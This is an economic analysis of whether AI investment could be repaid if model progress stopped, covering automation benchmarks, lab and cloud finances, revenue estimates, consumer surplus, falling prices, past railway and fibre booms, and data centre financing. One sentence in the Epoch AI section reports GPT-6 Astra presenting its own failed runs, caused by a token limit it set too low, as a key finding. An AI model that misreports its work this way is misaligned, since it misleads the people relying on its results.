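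The best agent's remote labor automation rate was 2.5% in October 2025. The record was 4.17% until Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026, according to DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A score of 41.3% doesn't mean AI can do two-fifths of all remote work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involved physical work, back-end programming, dealing with other people, or results that take time to judge, such as search rankings. A $50 job also counts as much as a $10,000 one in the score. If the projects Fable 5.2 completed successfully were all the cheapest ones, they would make up at most 13% of the set's total value.

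Even so, the rise from 16% to 41% may have made agents worth trying on projects where they weren't before. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts the cost of running the model at its highest setting at $26.54 a task in the company's own tests. Suppose a client spends that on an attempt at a $200 project, plus $20 worth of time checking the result, and hires a freelancer if the work is no good. With a 41.3% chance of success, the average cost is

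26.54 + 20 + 0.587 × 200 = $164,

a saving of 18%. With a 16.1% chance, the average cost is $214, so the client would do better to hire the freelancer straight away. The client breaks even at a success rate of about 23%. (Freelance projects differ from the company's test tasks, so an attempt could cost much more or less than $26.54.)

Epoch AI set a harder test, using its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how six models tried 11 tasks in October, including designing graphics, writing short research articles and planning experiments. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, and one attempt per task with no help. The best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its staff, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*. In a second round in November, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra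 65%. But none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Work that meets 82% of the requirements still fails, because somebody has to find and fix the mistakes. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The scores slightly understate AI's ability, because Hong and colleagues had dropped a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually gets right first time and that Epoch AI now partly automates.

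The results of the two tests are compatible. Each brief in the Remote Labor Index has to contain everything needed for the job, whereas a researcher at Epoch AI often has to decide what is worth finding out. Eleven tasks is also a small sample, since a model that could meet the standard one time in five would still fail all 11 about 9% of the time.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the model "almost" AGI, but his definition covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer. He points out that most jobs involve much more than that. AI that stopped improving at this level would be very capable but still couldn't replace most workers.

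### Who would gain from a stop, and who would lose?

A stop would affect the companies in the supply chain very differently.

| Effect of a stop | Helps | Hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption continues | Labs and cloud companies | – |
| Labs no longer train better models | Labs | Cloud companies and chip makers |
| Rivals catch up and prices fall | Customers and application companies | Labs |
| Chips stay useful for longer | Cloud companies | Chip makers |

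The labs would save a great deal at first. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 40 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing other than to serve customers, mostly to develop models. Without that cost, it would have made a profit of 36 cents per dollar of revenue instead of a loss of 4 cents. Each model would also sell for longer, because newer ones would no longer replace it. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and soon afterwards launched Opus 5, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes as cheaper to run and better at many tasks.

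If the labs stopped developing models, the cloud companies would lose the money the labs saved on computing. OpenAI and Anthropic may provide more than two-fifths of the big cloud companies' AI revenue. If both labs use nearly three-quarters of their computing to develop models, as Anthropic did in the first half of the year, ending that work would put about $15 billion a quarter at risk for the cloud companies, or a third of their AI revenue.

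Customers could eventually use the spare capacity. Anthropic's customers would need to use about 3.7 times as much computing as in early 2026 to fill all the capacity the company was renting then. If usage grew by 47% a quarter, as Anthropic's revenue did between the second and third quarters, reaching that level would take ten months. If usage only doubled each year, it would take nearly two years. Long contracts would protect the cloud companies in the meantime, but only while the labs could afford to pay for unused chips.

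The labs' savings might not last, because rivals would catch up. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model is 6 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. If the gap is similar in other fields, anyone with enough computers could run an open-weight model as good as today's best models by the summer of 2027. Competition is already close in everyday work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, considers the index result alone proof that Fable 5.2 can do important things no earlier model could, but finds it no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes.

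Prices are falling even as the models improve. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* lists Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) estimated that typical work would cost 25% less than with Fable 5. Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40, which is four times the median for comparable models in Artificial Analysis' data. If competition cut the price to that median, Anthropic would have to sell four times as many tokens to earn the same revenue. Without the cost of developing models, Anthropic could cut its prices by 36% at its present sales volume before it lost money.

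If AI stopped improving, cloud companies could benefit from using their chips for longer, because no new model would need more memory or faster connections than older chips provide. The benefit might be small, since chip makers could still release more efficient chips. If chips lasted seven years instead of five, each $100 billion spent on chips would need about $41 billion of revenue a year to break even, instead of $53 billion. But a surplus of computing could easily cancel out this gain. If rents fell by 20%, the cash from that $100 billion of chips would drop from $26.4 billion a year to $15.8 billion, and seven years of that cash would be worth only $77 billion today.

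### How much could customers pay?

AI revenue from employers can be estimated by multiplying four numbers:

revenue = exposed wages × adoption × cost saving × vendor's share

Exposed wages are the pay for work that AI could help with. Adoption is the share of that work in which employers use it, the cost saving is how much cheaper the work becomes, and the vendor's share is the part of the saving that employers pay to AI companies. With $20 trillion of exposed wages, 50% adoption, a 15% saving and a 30% share, revenue is

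20 trillion × 0.50 × 0.15 × 0.30 = $450 billion a year.

With 60% adoption, a 40% saving and a 50% share, it is

20 trillion × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.50 = $2.4 trillion a year.

All of these inputs are illustrative. The larger saving accounts for more of the difference than adoption and the vendor's share do, because it alone would raise $450 billion to $1.2 trillion.

Research on productivity can replace some of the inputs, though not all of them:

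- **Exposed wages.** Estimates of how much of the American economy AI could help with include 20%, 35% and 60%. With GDP of $33.6 trillion and labour's share at 57%, exposed wages are $3.8 trillion, $6.7 trillion or $11.5 trillion. The $20 trillion therefore has to include a good part of the rest of the world, where pay is often lower and American companies can't always sell.
- **Adoption.** Acemoglu's estimate used 23%, but the share could rise to about 50% if AI keeps getting cheaper. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, say that many tasks can't justify paying for Fable 5.2. Cheaper models would make more of those tasks worth automating.
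- **Cost saving.** A saving of 15% is close to the measured results for customer support (13%) and for Microsoft's engineers with agents (about 19%). Researchers have measured savings of 40% or more on individual tasks, but not across whole occupations.
- **Vendor's share.** This has the weakest evidence. In the earlier example of an office worker, a $360 subscription produced $2,250 of useful time, so the vendor's share was 16%. Developers' usage charges may give the vendor a larger share, but competition after a stop would push it down.

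AI companies would earn about $190 billion a year in America, using the middle figure for wages, 50% adoption, the 19% saving and an assumed 30% share of that saving. If they earned the same amount abroad, the total would be $380 billion, a little below the lower illustrative estimate. With the office worker's 16% share instead of 30%, the total would be about $200 billion. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic is already about $130 billion, though some of that comes from consumers.

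### Would that repay what is built, and what is planned?

Recovering the cost of the capacity built by 2026 takes about $400 billion to $630 billion of revenue a year. Recovering the cost of everything planned takes $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion a year by 2030. The lower illustrative estimate therefore seems just enough to pay for the existing data centres, and the higher one just enough to pay for the planned ones.

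But customers' payments also have to cover the costs of the labs and the companies that sell applications. In early 2026, data-centre operators kept about three-quarters of what customers paid for generative AI. At that rate, $450 billion from customers leaves the operators with about $340 billion, and $2.4 trillion leaves them with $1.8 trillion. Both fall short. (The second comparison is looser, because some estimates of the revenue needed by 2030 define AI revenue more broadly.)

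If AI stopped improving, the operators might keep an even smaller share of what customers pay the labs, because the labs would no longer buy computing to develop models. If the labs then cut their prices to compete, the operators' share would rise only because customers were paying the labs less. The operators would earn more only if the lower prices led customers to use more computing.

On the other hand, the estimate leaves out revenue that doesn't come from employers saving on wages. Better ad models may have added about $27 billion a year to Meta's revenue, and consumers also pay for chatbots. These sources could close much of the $60 billion gap for existing capacity, but hardly any of the $600 billion gap for planned capacity.

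The timing of revenue matters almost as much as its final level. The companies need at least $2.4 trillion over six years to pay for what they have built, and they now earn about $180 billion a year from AI. Suppose this revenue rises in equal yearly steps to $450 billion and then stays there, and that all of it goes to the data-centre owners.

| Years to reach $450 billion | Revenue over six years |
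|---|---|
| Two | $2.6 trillion |
| Three | $2.4 trillion |
| Four | $2.3 trillion |
| Six | $2.0 trillion |

The companies would have to reach $450 billion in annual revenue within about three years. If revenue levelled off at $340 billion, they would collect only $1.9 trillion in six years, and the chips would have to keep earning revenue for about two years longer. So today's AI could plausibly repay the investment in existing capacity, but with little room for slow adoption or a price war.

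The planned capacity, however, would pay for itself only if, by 2030, employers around the world saved 40% on most of the work that AI can help with, using models that have produced much smaller savings in most studies. If progress stopped, it would be sensible to cancel most of the plans, but the companies might not notice in time, because a stop would look at first like a run of disappointing releases. They are due to spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027. By the break-even formula, that one year of spending would need about $580 billion of revenue a year for five years, which is more than the lower estimate.

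### How fast would firms adopt today's AI?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products that use those methods, and the spread of those products through the economy. A new model can arrive in months, but people and organisations change their rules and ways of working much more slowly. Where mistakes are dangerous, such as in medicine, organisations also have good reason to wait for evidence that a system is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's economic effects to take decades.

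If they are right, a stop in progress would make little difference to revenue for years, because firms would still be catching up with what AI can already do. But chips bought in 2026 would wear out long before the firms caught up.

Companies' results so far fit this view. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports that the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo found no rise in profit margins or inflation-adjusted revenue per worker at 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms.

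The same figures could also mean that firms are underusing the tools they have. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar and test software. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes a task. Many offices presumably still do this work by hand. Firms have also had only weeks to try the best models, and most of the productivity studies used much older ones. Adopting an agent is easier than electrifying a factory because nobody has to rebuild anything to try it. Anthropic's customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much as they did then. That is much faster growth than one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, at least among the firms that adopted first.

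But part of the case for faster adoption depends on better models. Hong and colleagues think AI has had less economic effect than its test scores suggest because most of its work still falls short of what employers would accept. They expect people to hand over more tasks as models reach that standard. If AI stopped improving now, a task on which it meets 82% of the requirements would stay at 82%. Firms could still save time by having a person finish the work, or by redesigning the task so that AI could do all of it, but redesign requires the kind of reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow.

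Freelance work shows how fast adoption can go, because a client can try AI on the next project without reorganising anything. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, which follows 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Clients also gave less weight to freelancers' qualifications and ratings, and more to price.

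No agent had scored above 4.17% on the Remote Labor Index by March 2026, so clients probably weren't handing many whole projects to AI. More likely, some did part of the work themselves with a chatbot. AI also creates freelance work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that projects related to AI have larger budgets and involve more hours.

The 7% fall came before agents could complete many projects alone. If Fable 5.2 saves clients 18% on a typical project, demand for the kinds of work it does well should fall much further in 2027, even if no better model appears. If it doesn't save them that much, large companies are unlikely to adopt today's AI quickly enough to repay the cost of the existing data centres within six years.

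## Can AI be valuable while its investors lose money?

Suppose a company pays a translator $100 for a contract, and an AI system could do the job as well for $10 of electricity and upkeep. The total gain is $90 whatever the system's owner charges. If only one seller has such a system, it can charge $90, which gives the seller $80 and the customer $10. If five sellers have one, they will undercut each other until the price falls to perhaps $12. The customer then gains $88 and the seller $2.

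That $2 may not cover the cost of the chips or of training the model. But sellers who have already paid for both and have spare capacity will accept any price above $10. The price can therefore stay too low to repay the investment, even though customers gain more than ever.

### How much do innovators usually keep?

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created for society between 1948 and 2001. (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, give his figure as around 3%.)

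Nordhaus worked from figures on productivity, prices and profits across American business outside farming. When productivity rises, either profits rise or prices fall, depending on how much of the gain innovators can hold on to. He estimated that they kept about 7% at first, and judged that this share shrank by about 20% a year as rivals caught up. Suppose an innovation is worth $100 a year to society forever. At a 10% cost of capital, that is worth $1,000 today. The innovator gets $7 in the first year and 20% less each year after that, which is worth

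7 / (0.10 + 0.20) = $23 today, or 2.3% of the total.

The 2.2% is an average that includes many ideas nobody could patent or keep secret. The owner of a patented drug keeps far more. The data also end before most of today's online platforms existed. If the innovators' share had shrunk by 10% a year instead of 20%, the answer in the example would be 3.5%.

More importantly, Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on capital. Innovators could therefore have recovered their costs and still kept only 2.2%. His estimate is a good reason to doubt that AI companies will keep most of the value they create, but it doesn't imply that their investors will lose money.

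### What is generative AI worth to its users?

Brynjolfsson and Collis estimated the consumer surplus from generative AI by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give it up. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) reports that their first published estimate was $97 billion for American users in 2024, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue for four of the main sellers. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) quotes the calculation, which multiplies $98 a month by 82 million users and 12 months.

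For the 2026 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 American users in July 2025 and 1,900 in March 2026. They offered each person one random sum between $1 and $500 to give up all AI chatbots for a month. The share of people who refused each sum forms a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value per user.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user per month | $98 | $124.50 |
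| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. Value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the latest increase came from new users. Elsewhere, the paper gives the 2025 median as $2.27.

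The average is more than ten times the median because a minority of users value the tools very highly. The published figures imply that about 29% of users would refuse $100 and account for more than nine-tenths of the total. The total therefore depends heavily on how seriously these users took the question, since nobody had to give anything up. On the other hand, 12% of respondents refused even $500, and the calculation caps each person's value at that amount. The $97 billion figure for 2024 looks less secure because it uses the same $98 that the later paper reports for July 2025, while a small survey in December 2024 found a median of only 52 cents.

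The survey asked about losing every AI tool at once. Someone who had to give up only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini, and would presumably want much less compensation. The average respondent already used 2.6 products, and people valued access about equally whichever products they used. So no single seller could charge for most of the $183 billion in value.

Even if sellers could collect all $183 billion, it would be less than half of the $400 billion or more that companies need each year to recover the cost of the capacity they have already built. American consumers alone couldn't support the build-out, though they are only part of the market.

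### How quickly do rivals catch up?

The cost of a given level of AI ability is falling very quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a hard science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

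Few customers' bills have fallen as fast as the lowest price for a given level of ability, because most customers don't keep buying last year's ability from the cheapest seller. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that list prices per token across the whole market, adjusted for model capability, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval: 10% to 59%), but didn't fall at all in the last six months of that period. The unadjusted average rose slightly, so buyers were getting better models for about the same price per token.

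Labs therefore compete mainly by releasing better models, and much of the cost of competition is research spending rather than lower prices. A new model also has little time to earn back its cost. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch models by changing one line of text. A leading model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% within a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of the lost share.

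A model can lose market share without losing much revenue if the market grows fast enough. OpenRouter's total revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year, so the median model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than before. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest labs' revenue, that model would have earned 67 to 78% less. OpenRouter also attracts the customers most willing to switch models, and Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to switch more slowly.

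MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports seemingly conflicting research, in which new models rarely drew demand from other labs' existing users. Both findings could be right if rivals' new models mostly attract new demand, which would reduce an older model's market share without reducing its sales.

Open-weight models limit how long a lab can charge extra for a given ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026, and by about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen.

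Lower prices could still be profitable if customers used much more AI in response. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates a short-run price elasticity just above one, meaning a 1% price cut raises use by slightly more than 1%. At an elasticity of 1.1, halving the price would multiply use by 2.14 and raise revenue by only 7%. Unless the cost of serving each token also fell, the seller's computing bill would more than double. The long-run response may well be larger, because firms need time to find new uses.

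### What can protect the sellers' profits?

Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar ability, yet they have consistently handled less than 30% of the tokens in the data Demirer and colleagues used. Customers evidently care about something besides test scores and price, such as reliability or fit with their existing software.

The leading labs can also keep moving ahead of open models. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models always have to catch up. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, adds that the leading labs' models are getting cheaper to run at any given level of ability, which makes open models less of a threat. An economic model described in Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* predicts that customers with low-value tasks will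 choose cheap open models, while those with high-value tasks will stay with the premium sellers, who will cut prices for the customers in between.

This protection lasts only while a lab keeps improving its models, which is expensive. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the know-how a lab carries from one model to the next loses roughly 40 to 50% of its value a year. A single model loses value much faster, but an established lab that stops investing still keeps its advantage for only a few years.

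Other advantages depend less on having the best model:

- **Proprietary data.** Meta has records of what billions of people click on, and rivals can't buy them. The labs' position is weaker, because a business customer often owns the data that make a model useful to it and can take them to another lab.
- **Distribution.** Microsoft and Google can put an assistant into software that people already use. A company with its own app can also move everyone to its new model on the day of release, and so keep its customers while its old models become worthless.
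- **Products built around models.** A firm that has connected an agent to its records and trained its staff has a reason to stay. But on OpenRouter, leading models lose share fastest in programming, where their share halves in nine weeks, compared with seven months for role-play.

The shortage of computing power also protects profits for now. In June, Mantell and Stewart reported an estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Most of the benefit goes to companies that make or own the chips, rather than to labs that rent them. In its financial year to January 2025, Nvidia kept about 75% of its revenue after the direct cost of its products (its gross margin). That benefits Nvidia's shareholders but makes it harder for everyone who buys the chips to recover their investment.

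### What happened in earlier building booms?

The investment shares in the table are from Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft.

| Boom in the United States | Yearly investment, share of GDP | Time to widespread use | The first investors | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1865–1890 | 2.4% | About 40 years from the first lines to the first line across the continent (1869) | Many lost money. After the panic of 1893, bankrupt companies ran about a quarter of the track | Track that lasted for decades |
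| Electrification, 1905–1925 | 1.1% | About 40 years from Edison's first power station (1882) to half of homes | Local utilities mostly did well, but some companies that had borrowed to buy them collapsed in the 1930s | Power stations and the grid |
| Telecoms and fibre, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | About a decade until half of adults had broadband at home | Very large losses. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002 | Cable that new owners bought cheaply |
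| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 2.8% | Three years from ChatGPT until 56% of working-age adults used generative AI | Not yet known | – |

The AI figure is the total planned cost (3.6% in the September draft), so it isn't strictly comparable with actual spending on railways. Goldman Sachs' estimate of just under $600 billion of American AI investment in 2026 is about 1.8% of GDP, between the shares for highways and railways.

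The size of an investment boom doesn't reliably predict how much investors lose. Of railways, electricity and fibre, fibre took the smallest share of GDP, but its investors suffered enormous losses, partly because several companies laid cable along the same routes. Railway companies also built competing lines, whereas local electricity companies usually had a monopoly, and regulators set prices that covered their costs. All three technologies were extremely useful, but how investors fared depended largely on how much competition the companies faced. In this respect AI looks more like railways and fibre than electricity.

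Railway track and telecom cable could remain usable until demand arrived, but much of the equipment in an AI data centre may not. Glass fibre that a bankrupt company buried in 2000 could still carry traffic ten years later, and engineers could increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. About two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre goes on computing equipment, which may earn money for only five or six years. After a bust, a new owner could buy the chips cheaply but would have to put them to use quickly. The buildings and grid connections would last longer, although Van Nieuwerburgh warns that new chips could make even the buildings expensive to adapt.

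The other difference makes a wave of bankruptcies less likely. Many of the fibre companies had borrowed heavily and had little other income, whereas Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have very profitable businesses that could absorb large losses. Oracle and OpenAI have much less of this protection, and shareholders would still bear the losses from a bad investment.

### Who loses if a data centre doesn't pay?

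Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, and falling prices then reduce the value of its lifetime earnings to $6 billion. The table shows who bears the $4 billion loss, in billions of dollars, depending on how the data centre was financed. In the last two rows, outside owners put in $2 billion, private-credit funds lend $8 billion, and the technology company rents the building but then leaves.

| Financing | Technology company's shareholders | Outside owners | Lenders |
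|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own cash | −4 | – | – |
| Company bonds, if the company stays solvent | −4 | – | 0 |
| Separate project, no guarantee | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Separate project, with the company guaranteeing $8 billion of its value | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana resembles the last row. It is one of the sites that Meta can leave at the end of each four-year lease, in return for guaranteeing part of the site's value. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl paid about $2.5 billion for 80% of the project, and the joint venture borrowed $27 billion of the roughly $30 billion cost. Because of the guarantee, the lenders lose money only if Meta can't pay or if the site's value falls further than the guarantee covers.

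Meta's accounts don't yet record the later leases or the guarantee as debts, although Meta will have to honour one or the other. Keeping the debt off its accounts adds more than $5 billion in interest over the life of the bonds, which pay 6.58%, at least a percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that hyperscalers have about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion is not on their balance sheets. Much of the risk that seems to have moved to outside investors may therefore still belong to the technology companies' shareholders.

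Where there is no such guarantee, outside investors are more exposed than the tenants' strong credit ratings suggest, because a cloud company that needs less capacity can leave its rented buildings and keep its own full. Lenders who accept chips as security are also exposed, because chips lose value much faster than the aircraft that similar loans have long financed. If the borrower defaults in the fourth year, the chips may be worth little. Private-credit funds invest largely for pension funds and insurers, so some of these losses would reach ordinary savers.

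A large gain to society doesn't help these lenders. Suppose the users of the $10 billion data centre get $30 billion of value from it beyond what they pay. Society is far better off for having built it, and part of the investors' loss is money that customers saved when prices fell. But the lenders can claim only the rent, the guarantee and whatever the site sells for.

Users may not keep that gain for long. A railway's customers could use cheap track for decades after its builders went bankrupt, but AI users depend on someone buying new chips every few years. Investors who have just lost money will want higher prices before funding those chips, unless the new chips are so much cheaper to use that today's prices can repay the investment.
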